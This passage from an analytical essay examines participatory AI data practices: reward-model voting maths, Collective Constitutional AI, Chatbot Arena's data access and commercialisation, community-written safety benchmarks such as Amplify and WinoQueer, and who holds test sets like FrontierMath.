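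The libraries show identifiable people, including children, who have their own interest in how the images are used. The researchers say they ensured that each organisation followed proper procedures, including getting guardians' consent. How members give consent varies. The Kenyan short-stature lead described asking for it in a WhatsApp group, where everyone can see the replies. This is quick and transparent, but some members may find it hard to refuse in front of the others. The organisation's licence adds a group decision to these individual permissions, much as Kahnawake's code does for health data.

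On the page for *Project Volano*, the programme that includes this work, Microsoft invites more organisations to build libraries. Companies can use similar technology too. Ottobock, a manufacturer of prosthetic limbs, has a campaign called *Dear AI* that promotes two downloadable datasets of people with limb differences, made with Microsoft technology. The pictures may be excellent, and the people in them may be glad to share them, but the argument for letting an organisation speak for disabled people depends on its members being able to contradict it. Unlike Little People of America, Ottobock has customers rather than members, and it has a commercial interest in how often a prosthesis appears.

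## Preference data from the public: Collective Constitutional AI and Chatbot Arena

Each Community Scorer learned from the ratings of one person, the organisation's lead. A commercial reward model usually learns from the pooled choices of many raters, so a small community's influence depends on the pooling method.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices.

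### Ninety votes to ten

To fit a reward model, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

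If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater chooses A is one half. If A is one point ahead, the chance is about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell a £10 note from a £20 note. Answer A is to look at the colour and number, and answer B is to feel for the size and raised dots. Ninety sighted raters prefer A and ten blind raters prefer B. The best-fitting gap makes the chance of preferring A equal to 0.9, so e^(gap) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

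That is an accurate summary of the vote. The blind raters lose out when the developer trains the language model, because maximising reward depends only on which score is higher. The model gives A to everyone, including blind users, and would do the same if the vote had been 51 to 49.

Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, the ideal result of training with this penalty is odds of 9^(1/β) to 1 in favour of A, where β is the strength of the penalty. The model gives A nine times out of ten when β is 1, and the odds rise to about 3.5 billion to one when β is 0.1. Even the stronger penalty does little for blind users, because the one answer in ten that is B goes to users at random.

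The formula gives each answer a single score for everyone, so it cannot represent an answer that is better for some people than for others. A developer can work around this if users say they are blind, because the reward model can treat that as a different question and learn to prefer B for it. But this works only if raters saw such questions, which depends on who wrote the questions. The alternative is for the chatbot to guess which users are blind, which many people would find intrusive.

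### Withdrawing the ten ratings

If the blind raters are unhappy with the product and withdraw their ratings, deleting the records does not change the product. The ratings have already influenced the reward model, the language model, and any other models trained on the language model's answers.

Suppose the developer goes further and retrains everything without the ten ratings. The vote is now 90 to 0, and the formula has no best-fitting gap. A gap of 5 makes a unanimous vote more probable than a gap of 2.2 does, and a gap of 10 makes it more probable still, so the gap keeps growing until some other feature of the training stops it. The ten ratings were the only sign in the data that anyone disagreed, so even if the developer honours the withdrawal completely, at great expense, the new system will favour A more strongly than the old one did.

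Refusing to rate would have had the same effect, and a general pool can easily do without ten people. The ten would gain more from a right to have the system tested separately on their own questions before release.

### What a rater is for

Whether the ten have a legitimate complaint depends on why the developer asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who rate or label data.

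In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they counted it against a labeller if the labeller agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

Annotators in the evidence role give designers new information, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne's example is a 2022 project in which Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

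In the authority role, the annotators' decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is wrong. Coyne compares such annotators to a small legislature. They need to be a random or representative group, and the developer probably has to agree to accept their decisions.

The table applies these roles to the banknote vote and adds Coyne's view of where each one fits.

| Role of the annotators | What the ten ratings are | A question it suits |
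|---|---|---|
| Extension | Errors, if the designers prefer A | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | A minority view, probably mistaken unless the ten know something the others do not | Is this dose of a medicine correct? |
| Evidence about preferences | A sign that about a tenth of people want B | Is this word from a song offensive? |
| Authority | Votes that need a fair counting rule | Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? |

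Participatory action research (PAR) requires giving participants the authority role, because it expects researchers to accept decisions they would not have made. Coyne's annotators get their authority from representing the general population, whereas PAR participants get it from living with the problem. A random sample of a thousand adults might include only a handful of blind people. Coyne also lets designers choose the values and the counting rule in advance and then keep their distance, while PAR's founders wanted participants to share in those choices.

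The other two roles are often reasonable, because a vote is a poor way to settle the dose of a medicine and a company has a legitimate interest in its product's tone. The extension role also makes it clear that the company is to blame when something goes wrong, since the labellers only applied its policy. Coyne's advice on offensive language needs qualification, because a representative sample is the wrong group to ask about an insult aimed at a small minority. Coyne recognises that often only people in the right position can foresee how something will harm them, which supports recruiting a wide range of people rather than a proportional sample.

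A developer can also misstate its annotators' role, for example by describing them as representatives of the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. The annotators then seem partly responsible for harmful answers, although the company still makes the decisions. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

### Principles from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the rules for a model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a written list of principles, called a constitution, replaces many of the human ratings. A model writes two answers to a prompt, a language model judges which one fits a principle better, and these judgements train a reward model. Anthropic normally chose the principles for its Claude models itself.

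For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They could not match for race because the survey company did not track it, and they left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and statements they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

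To choose among these, the researchers used a measure designed to protect minorities. Software found two opinion groups based on how participants voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If 95 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one agreed, the score was 0.38.

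The smaller group could block a statement that most participants liked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is slightly unfair in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. But the measure protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If 20 of the 708 people in the larger group were blind and all 20 opposed a statement, they would lower that group's support by less than three percentage points. Their position would be much the same as that of the ten raters in the banknote vote.

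The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings used to train both models to be helpful.

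About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, and it included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities.

### Less bias, similar ability

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, including when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories, and it improved comparatively more on disability. This is encouraging, but it comes from one test and one model of each kind, and some of the difference could be an accident of training.

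The two models had almost the same ability. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, the public's model scored 72.3 per cent and the other scored 72.4. On school mathematics problems, the public's model scored 85.6 per cent and the other scored 85.2.

Paid American raters also chatted with the models and chose the answers they preferred. The results use the Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. The models were about equally helpful, but the one trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on harmlessness. This means raters would choose it about 53 per cent of the time, and the difference was only just statistically significant. (The paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats the higher score as the better one.)

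This is the closest the exercise came to testing the first prediction, that a community's own standard will match its judgement better than an outsider's. If the public's principles captured what Americans want, American raters who had not written them might be expected to prefer the resulting model, but they didn't. However, the raters were hired crowdworkers, and nobody asked the 1,002 participants which model they preferred.

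Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. On a test based on opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers two to three points less similar to those of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. That may be what the participants wanted, but it means a model can follow the public's instructions and resemble the public less.

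### What the public could not decide

The researchers chose the topic and the sample, wrote the 21 statements that started the voting, and decided which contributions were relevant. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. That is technically correct, but whether chatbots should report their users is one of the more important questions the public could discuss.

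Participants voted without discussion and saw no examples of how a model would behave under a given principle. The researchers gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. The high level of agreement they found is therefore less impressive than it looks, because few people will vote against respect or honesty.

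Coyne thinks the method probably gives participants some authority as well as collecting evidence of their views. That authority was narrow, because Anthropic applied the public's principles to an experimental model and had no obligation to change the models it sold. The researchers published the anonymised statements and votes, so participants can at least check what happened to their contributions. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, although the results had an unusually direct effect on training.

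In later exercises, too, the company decided what to do with the results, and none of the public groups had a right to make it act on them. In 2024, Anthropic took a principle on disability from the public's constitution and added it to the one it used for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI paid outside teams in 2023 to try out ways of gathering public input. In 2025 it compared the views of people in several countries with its published rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. Meta worked with Stanford researchers on public discussions about chatbots. In Anthropic's 2026 work with Karya, outsiders help write tests instead of principles.

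### Chatbot Arena and its volunteers

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, this time giving one score to each model instead of each answer. Developers and journalists soon cited this ranking more than any other.

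*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the ranked companies had received very unequal amounts of data from the site. A developer that runs its own model for the site can record every prompt the model receives. Developers whose models run on someone else's service often have to request the data and can get only 20 per cent of it. Google had received an estimated 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI an estimated 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent.

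The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 per cent. Companies could get more data by entering several unreleased versions of a model at once. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4.

The data are valuable because they show what Arena's users ask and like. Singh and colleagues trained models with and without them. When Arena data made up 70 per cent of the training mixture, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little, so the data seem to have taught the model to please people like Arena's users.

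Most of the paper's criticism concerns the ranking. A company that privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality, just as the best of ten exam attempts overstates what a student knows. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

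### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the two scores were within each other's margins of error and that every developer may test unreleased models, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. That gain would raise a model's chance of winning from 50 per cent to less than 52 per cent.

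Arena also objected that the paper's simulation of private testing used an arbitrary figure for how much versions differ. The objection seems fair, and the paper's two results for the simulation are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but about 50 from twenty. Arena was also right that ArenaHard relies on an LLM judge, so a gain there may not mean an equal gain with human voters.

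Arena's answer on unequal access to data was weaker. It said that models with open weights or open code made up 40.9 per cent of the contests, whereas Singh and colleagues had put open-source models at 8.8 per cent. But the published paper reports 29.7 per cent for open-weight models and 8.9 per cent for fully open-source ones, or 38.6 per cent together, so little of this disagreement remains. Arena said it shows the best models more often because users enjoy them more. That is sensible for a website, but it still sends more of the volunteers' data to companies that are already ahead. Arena promised to state clearly that all developers may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some scores as provisional.

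Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a company that competes in the ranking and had complained about how rarely its model appeared. The five reforms they proposed reflect that interest. All of them, including a limit on private versions and an end to withdrawing scores, concern fairness between developers, and none would give voters a say in who gets their data.

### From votes to revenue

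In September 2025 Arena began selling analysis to AI companies and other firms. The analysis draws on feedback from the site's users, according to the Chinese news report *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, when its revenue was running at $30 million a year. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that revenue had reached $100 million a year. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

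This is a clear case of secondary use. People who voted in 2023 were helping a university project, and their votes helped to build a company. It is less clear that the change harmed them. They got free use of models that often cost money elsewhere and a ranking they could consult, and some of the data are public, including 100,000 comparisons with the prompts. There is no sign that they received a share of the revenue, but the company's value also depends on its software, staff and reputation.

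Voters also kept using the site, which according to its own figures gets tens of millions of visits a month. This does not refute the fifth prediction, that people who see no return will refuse or withdraw, because free access to a good chatbot is a return, and probably the main reason most visitors come. The traffic supports the narrower conclusion that people will give data in exchange for a useful service without asking for any control over the data.

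Arena's voters are also not a community in the PAR sense. They are whoever chooses to vote, and they have no shared problem and no way to act together. The objection to selling the results would be much stronger if a group of Kannada-speaking patients had supplied health questions on the same terms.

### Legitimacy without power

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues used the term "participation-washing" for projects that involve people to make a system look acceptable without sharing power over it. Abeba Birhane and colleagues similarly warned in 2022 that companies could adopt the language of participation while keeping control. A company can answer its critics by pointing to a public consultation, so people who took part may end up strengthening a decision they opposed.

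*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the most recent survey of the field, does not settle how common this is. It catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, mainly in public services, civic groups and humanitarian work. People most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and seldom helped develop or train the model. These findings do not refute the charge, even though PAR says power matters most in defining the problem, because the survey included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. It excluded projects that merely collected data from people, which are the ones the charge fits best, and so left out most commercial collection of preference data. The searches were also mainly in English and German.

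The charge is partly fair when applied to Collective Constitutional AI. The participants had no power over Anthropic, and a company could easily present such an exercise as public approval of its products. But Huang and colleagues state that their participants do not speak for the American public and that the method does not cover how a company is governed. Unlike many consultations, the exercise also produced a measurable change in the model.

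Arena's legitimacy problem is a conflict of interest. It presents itself as a neutral third party, and its crowd of volunteers makes that believable, but it earns its money from firms that include the developers it ranks. If it favoured a client, the voters would probably not notice and could not stop it. Arena did not promise them any power, so it can hardly have deceived them about that.

A developer that remains free to ignore its participants should say so when it recruits them. People might still take part, since giving an opinion for half an hour is worthwhile if it improves a product they use, and many do not want to help run an AI company.

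### Annotators who change the categories

Raters can have more influence when they are allowed to reject the question. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 people from 35 countries, mostly activists, journalists and researchers, to label harmful and helpful ways that news reports cover feminicide, the killing of women because they are women. The labels might be a first step towards software for newsrooms. The team drafted categories from existing guidelines and expected participants to change them.

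At the first workshop, held in English, Spanish and Portuguese, Spanish speakers added the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer. Others pointed out that photographs can also convey blame, so the researchers extended the task to images. The researchers had given "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but it was translated into Spanish as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill their partners.

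Some disagreements had no general solution. Participants differed on whether a report should give the exact place of a crime. Reporting guidelines also conflict over naming the victim. Naming her honours her memory in some places, but newspapers in South Korea usually withhold the name for privacy, and some Aboriginal peoples in Australia regard naming the dead as deeply disrespectful. A majority vote would have imposed one region's custom on the rest, much as the banknote vote did.

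The researchers instead held separate workshops in Spanish and English and looked for what they call "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough for one purpose in one setting. This worked fairly well for the Spanish speakers, who mostly came from Latin America and met in groups by country or region. One group explained that in the Caribbean, mentioning machete blows can mark the people involved as poor, which led to a change in the category for reports that treat people as outsiders. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and although they shared a language, their judgements seemed to differ too much for the same approach to work.

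Gao and colleagues describe a case study without a comparison group, so it cannot show that the new categories are better than ones a newspaper editor would have written. The participants also shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier than it would be in most communities. The researchers made some decisions themselves. They paid $60 for the second round of workshops and $40 to $190 for later annotation, and set the later rates without asking the annotators, partly because they thought it unfair to consult people on a budget they could not change.

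About 45 people came to the second round, and 28 went on to annotate articles alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that more participation is not always better, particularly when the material is distressing, and that people should be able to choose how much they do. Participants also discussed whether AI should have any role in this kind of journalism, a question that neither the public's constitution nor Arena's voting buttons allowed for.

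A similar approach can work for safety tests. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies an Indian project in which the people writing a test in Hindi jointly chose one of its two subjects.

The 28 annotators labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 labels, far fewer than a commercial reward model needs. But their discussions changed the categories, and the categories need to be settled only once for each setting. A community could agree on them and then pay other people to apply them to thousands of examples. Those workers would be in Coyne's extension role, which is compatible with PAR as long as they extend the community's judgement.

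## Safety tests written by the people at risk, and who may hold them

The people who labelled news reports on feminicide worked with public articles. Safety tests are more sensitive, because people who write the prompts from experience record their own or their neighbours' vulnerabilities. Whoever holds such a test can use it to check a model, but also to train one or to learn how to mislead the people it describes.

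### Prompts from five African countries

Developers still design most safety tests for English. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu) reviews 37 relevant benchmarks and argues that tools for checking models in other languages often miss culture-specific harms. Google's Amplify Initiative tried to fill part of this gap by asking local experts to write the prompts.

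Google Research worked with Makerere University in Uganda and with researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained 259 experts, 155 of whom wrote 8,091 prompts in seven languages. About two-thirds of the prompts are in English, and the rest are in Akan, Chichewa, Igbo, Luganda, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili. Only 98 are in Swahili, too few to learn much about how a model handles the language.

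The experts included nurses, teachers, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders. They learned how language models work, what harm these might do in Africa and how to write a prompt likely to produce a bad answer. The training took place partly in workshops and partly in an Android app, which let people write prompts only after they had finished the training. They then wrote prompts for two to four weeks, labelling each with its topic, the kind of harm and the social group concerned. Rashid and colleagues do not explain why 104 of the people they trained are not among the authors.

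Experts could request payment through the app, though the paper gives no amounts, and could also receive certificates. An appendix names them as data authors. Experienced professionals were often too busy to take part, so the team recruited younger ones, whose prompts were slightly worse. Many participants seemed more comfortable speaking than writing.

The prompts record many local beliefs. One from Uganda includes the claim that Baganda men have sex standing up when unsure of their HIV status, because this prevents infection. According to a Chichewa prompt, many people in Malawi fear that greeting someone with albinism causes madness. Experts in all five countries wrote about the idea that mental illness is a women's problem, though the details differed. In one Ugandan version, a man diagnosed with depression after the war with Joseph Kony's rebels insists that he is bewitched and needs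 a traditional healer. Another 92 prompts concern the schooling of disabled students, including a Ghanaian girl who uses a wheelchair and whose classroom is up a flight of stairs.

The prompts reveal less about AI systems, because the pilot paper reports no tests of any model. Rashid and colleagues say the prompts are likely to produce unsafe answers, but many of the prompts are mild. One asks whether it is okay for Kenyan men to seek help with their mental health, and a current chatbot seems very unlikely to give a dangerous reply.

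The experts were also not always the people at risk. The team chose professionals partly because they could imagine what other people might ask. A nurse knows many of the mistakes patients make, but only a patient is likely to write a question about how the nurse behaves. A Samiksha worker wrote one such question, asking how to complain about staff who demanded money.

Local writers seem to find harms that outsiders miss. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar Google project on image generators in several poorer regions, report ominous symbols and violations of religious norms that existing safety frameworks did not cover. This lends some support to the first prediction, that a community's own categories will match its judgement better. However, finding extra harms does not show that other members would agree about them.

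### From test data to training data

Amplify's contributors are paid and credited, but they have no say in who uses the prompts. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, 2025), Google's announcement of the project, describes the dataset as open source and suitable for both training and testing models. Contributors may one day be able to track how their work affects AI, but not to stop uses they dislike. Google has since extended the project to India. Google's *New milestones in our journey to build inclusive and helpful AI* (2025) describes the aim there as supplying local knowledge that current training data lacks.

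Open release is valuable because it gives researchers in Kampala the same access as Google, but it also lets strangers rework the material. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used some of the English prompts to test how well models can check a chatbot's conversations against safety rules. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each prompt, two other models wrote conversations that obeyed or broke them, and Google Translate translated everything into ten African languages.

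Of the 15 models tested, 14 did worse when the rules and conversations were in an African language than when both were in English. DeepSeek-3.1, the best in African languages, fell from 98 to 81 on a scale where 100 means no missed violations and no false alarms. But some of the drop could come from the translations. Four volunteers each checked 20 examples in a different language, and no native speaker checked the other six languages. The Amplify experts had written more than 2,700 prompts in African languages, which would have been a better starting point for at least some of the ten languages tested.

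Abdullahi and colleagues hope that adaptable rules will give regions "a measure of sovereignty" over what counts as acceptable. But in their benchmark, they used an American company's model to determine how a chatbot should answer a Malawian expert's prompt. The experts could have written the rules, or at least corrected them.

Google has also used the material for training. *Amplifying Global Voices* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged set of 10,044 prompts by 213 experts in six countries. A safety filter developed with this set raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma model at detecting culturally unsafe prompts from 32 to 75 per cent. African users will probably benefit if the filter also lets harmless questions through, and many contributors may be pleased. But nobody can use the same prompts as an independent check on models trained on them.

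Google has agreed to different terms elsewhere. According to IT-Online, the African institutions that collected WAXAL, a Google-funded set of speech recordings, retain full ownership of it. This puts Makerere University, one of those institutions, in a stronger position, though the people it recorded still depend on the university.

Two African safety tests from 2026 shared out the decisions differently. For the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, backed by the mobile operators' association GSMA, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models through the contest site Zindi. Reviewers reduced these to 4,216 tests, which the organisers published in July (tech.africa, *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*). Zindi required contestants to share their data under a CC BY-SA licence, which lets companies use it too. *AfriGuard* employed three annotators for each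 of ten languages, all living in the country concerned. It took its harm categories partly from African policy work and partly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for users.

### WinoQueer

An earlier test came more directly from the people it describes. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes about them had caused them harm. The researchers read the answers and extracted 182 phrases, such as the accusation that transgender people are faking their identity. They inserted these into 11 sentence patterns with various names, pronouns and identities, then paired each sentence with a matching one about a straight or cisgender (not transgender) person, which produced 45,540 pairs.

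A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it finds the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person more probable than the other, so 50 means no preference. The 20 models, released between 2018 and 2022, averaged 66.5 and ranged from 55.8 to 79.8. A model's overall score could conceal large differences within the community. One version of Google's early model BERT scored 92 on sentences that used the general term "LGBTQ" but 27 on those about pansexual people.

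Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, either on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or on tweets. The average score fell to 57.2 with the news articles and 49.5 with the tweets. They took this as evidence that a community's own words are more useful than what others write about it.

However, the average overstates the benefit of the tweets, because half of the models trained on them scored below 50, meaning that they now preferred the insults about straight people. Measured by distance from 50, the tweets were only slightly better than the news, at 7.5 points compared with 9.2. The researchers found the tweets by searching for hashtags, which do not show who wrote them.

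WinoQueer's respondents were volunteers, mostly American and fairly young. In the consent form, the researchers said they would publish short excerpts in a benchmark and keep full answers confidential. Respondents therefore knew more about how their words would be used than many contributors to AI data do, but the researchers alone chose which answers became test items.

WinoQueer's method has lasted better than its scores. In 2024 Felkner, Jennifer Thompson and Jonathan May applied it to antisemitism, using a survey of Jewish people. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 try to turn the answers into test items, but the results were too poor to use. Today's models would be much better at sorting the answers, but people would still have to say what had hurt them. WinoQueer's scoring is harder to reuse because it requires the probability a model gives to each word, which companies seldom reveal in full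 for the chatbots most people use. Later tests such as Amplify's consist of prompts instead, so anyone can try them on any chatbot.

### Distress and exposure

The WinoQueer form warned that the survey could be upsetting, and people could skip questions or stop at any time. These protections are a sensible minimum for a single survey, but writing or reading abuse for weeks is harder. In 2023, Kenyan workers who had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama told *Time* magazine that the work had traumatised them.

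People from the group under attack bear a further burden because the insults are about them. Higher pay is fair, but it can also keep people working when they should stop. WinoQueer's design reduced the burden because respondents had to describe each stereotype only once, and a program then produced the benchmark's thousands of sentences.

Writers may also face danger from their neighbours or the state. Early in the Amplify pilot, some Ugandan participants feared repercussions for writing prompts about sexual orientation. Under a 2023 law, promoting homosexuality in Uganda can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a prosecutor might not make an exception for sentences written to test a chatbot. Public credit adds to the risk. Amplify's author list shows who took part, though not who wrote which prompt. WinoQueer's respondents were anonymous, which protected them but prevented anyone from crediting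 them by name.

A record of what people wrongly believe can also help someone deceive them. One Amplify prompt says that older Basoga men in Uganda brush their teeth with charcoal to prevent chronic disease, which a seller of fake cures could use. Local sellers probably know this already, so the main danger comes from outsiders who want to target many places at once. The prompts could also embarrass a whole people, as the Barrow survey did. A careless reader might quote one expert's remark about Baganda men as evidence of how they behave, which it is not. The expert's consent does not cover the Baganda men who had no part in the project, which fits the second prediction.

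Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the data to discriminate and say they are looking for responsible ways to share it, but they had already released the prompts by then. A group that wanted more caution would have had to agree on terms for sharing the data before anyone started writing prompts.

### Mathematicians who did not know who had their problems

Keeping a test secret also keeps its scores meaningful. If a developer trains a model on Amplify's 98 Swahili prompts, with a good answer to each, the model may then handle all 98 well. That helps anyone who asks those questions, but the score no longer shows how the model would handle a new prompt. The same can happen to any test posted online. Sitaram points out that translating a public English test does not avoid the problem, since a model may have learned from the original.

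People who contribute to a test may know little about who has access to it, as the dispute over FrontierMath shows. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a held-out test of new and very difficult mathematics problems, with contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, and Epoch disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the test.

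In January 2025 critics pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known about this, or about OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions. Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known about the access. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known. This only loosely fits the fifth prediction, that people who see no return will refuse, because the mathematicians had been paid and were troubled by who else benefited.

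Tamay Besiroglu replied for Epoch that it had made a mistake. Besiroglu said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set to check OpenAI's results. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but would not receive the solutions to 50 of them.

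Outsiders could not check OpenAI's verbal agreement, though there is no evidence that the company broke it, and a company has good reasons to want an honest measure of its own progress. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This result does not show that the earlier figure was false, because the model, the computing allowed and the set of problems had all changed, but it does show why an independent holder should run the test itself.

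The mathematicians neither owned nor held the problems, so they could do little except complain. Their complaints led to an apology and more openness, and the problems contained nothing private about them. Members of a religious minority would have much more to worry about if they discovered the same arrangement behind a test of insults against them.

### Four ways to hold a test

Possession, in OCAP's sense, means that the community holds the data itself. That is not quite enough for a test, because using the test requires showing its questions to a model, which may be on another organisation's computers.

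A community can protect its prompts best by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machine. A model with 8 billion parameters (the internal values set in training) can run on one good graphics card. DeepSeek-3.1 has 671 billion, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte data-centre cards. Renting a server is cheaper, but it puts the prompts on the hosting company's equipment.

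The community would also have to avoid online translators and LLM judges run by other companies, because these receive the prompts too. The results would cover only open-weight models, so people who use a closed chatbot would learn nothing about it.

To test a closed model, the community has to send its prompts to the provider. Large providers generally promise not to train on business customers' data, but customers cannot verify this. The provider can record every prompt, as it can on Chatbot Arena, and may suspend an account that sends many prompts that look dangerous.

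Keeping the answers secret helps less here than it did with FrontierMath, where a hard problem is of limited use to a developer who cannot solve it. Anyone who sees the prompt about charcoal can write a good answer. A cautious community might therefore send each prompt only once. If it used 100 prompts for each major release, a set of 500 would last five releases, and someone would then have to go through the distress and expense of writing more.

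A trusted third party can run the test on the community's behalf. One candidate is MLCommons, an industry consortium that keeps the official prompts of its AILuminate safety test hidden. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (MLCommons, 2026) announced a culturally specific version of the test, with a first release to researchers planned for that summer. A body like this has technical staff and enough standing to demand written terms from developers. It might persuade one to run a model in a sealed environment where the company cannot read the prompts. Otherwise, the provider of a closed model still sees the prompts.

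The community also gives up sole custody, and the third party may have other loyalties. Epoch was one such third party, and its client owned the questions. MLCommons's members include several AI developers. A community should at least find out who funds the holder and get a written ban on other uses before it hands over any file.

Finally, a community can publish a sample of its prompts and keep the rest private, which lets outsiders judge what kind of test it is. Suppose it publishes 100 of 500 prompts, chosen at random. If a new model answers 80 per cent of the public prompts acceptably but only 60 per cent of the hidden ones, the gap is more than four times its standard error. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, so the developer has probably trained on the public prompts. With so few prompts, a gap of five points could easily be chance. The comparison also fails if the community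 publishes only its mildest prompts, although it may have good reasons to keep the others private.

Outsiders cannot check the hidden items under any of these arrangements. A company with a low score, or community members who did not help write the prompts, could fairly ask whether the prompts were ambiguous or the marking too harsh. An independent reviewer could read the items on the community's premises. The community could also publish a hash before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from the test file, and the code changes if anyone edits a single letter of the file. This would prove that nobody had altered the test after seeing the results, but not that the test was fair.

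For most communities, the best plan is probably to hold the test themselves, try it first on small open-weight models to find the bad prompts, and publish a small random sample. They can then run the unpublished prompts on the closed models their members use. The main cost is writing a steady supply of new prompts, so a developer or public body that wants the results should pay for it. FrontierMath shows that the contract should also specify whether the funder may see the questions.

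### A ledger of tests to run again

An update to an AI system can undo an improvement that a community worked hard for. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger" to prevent this. The ledger would link each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that the organisation reruns on every new version.

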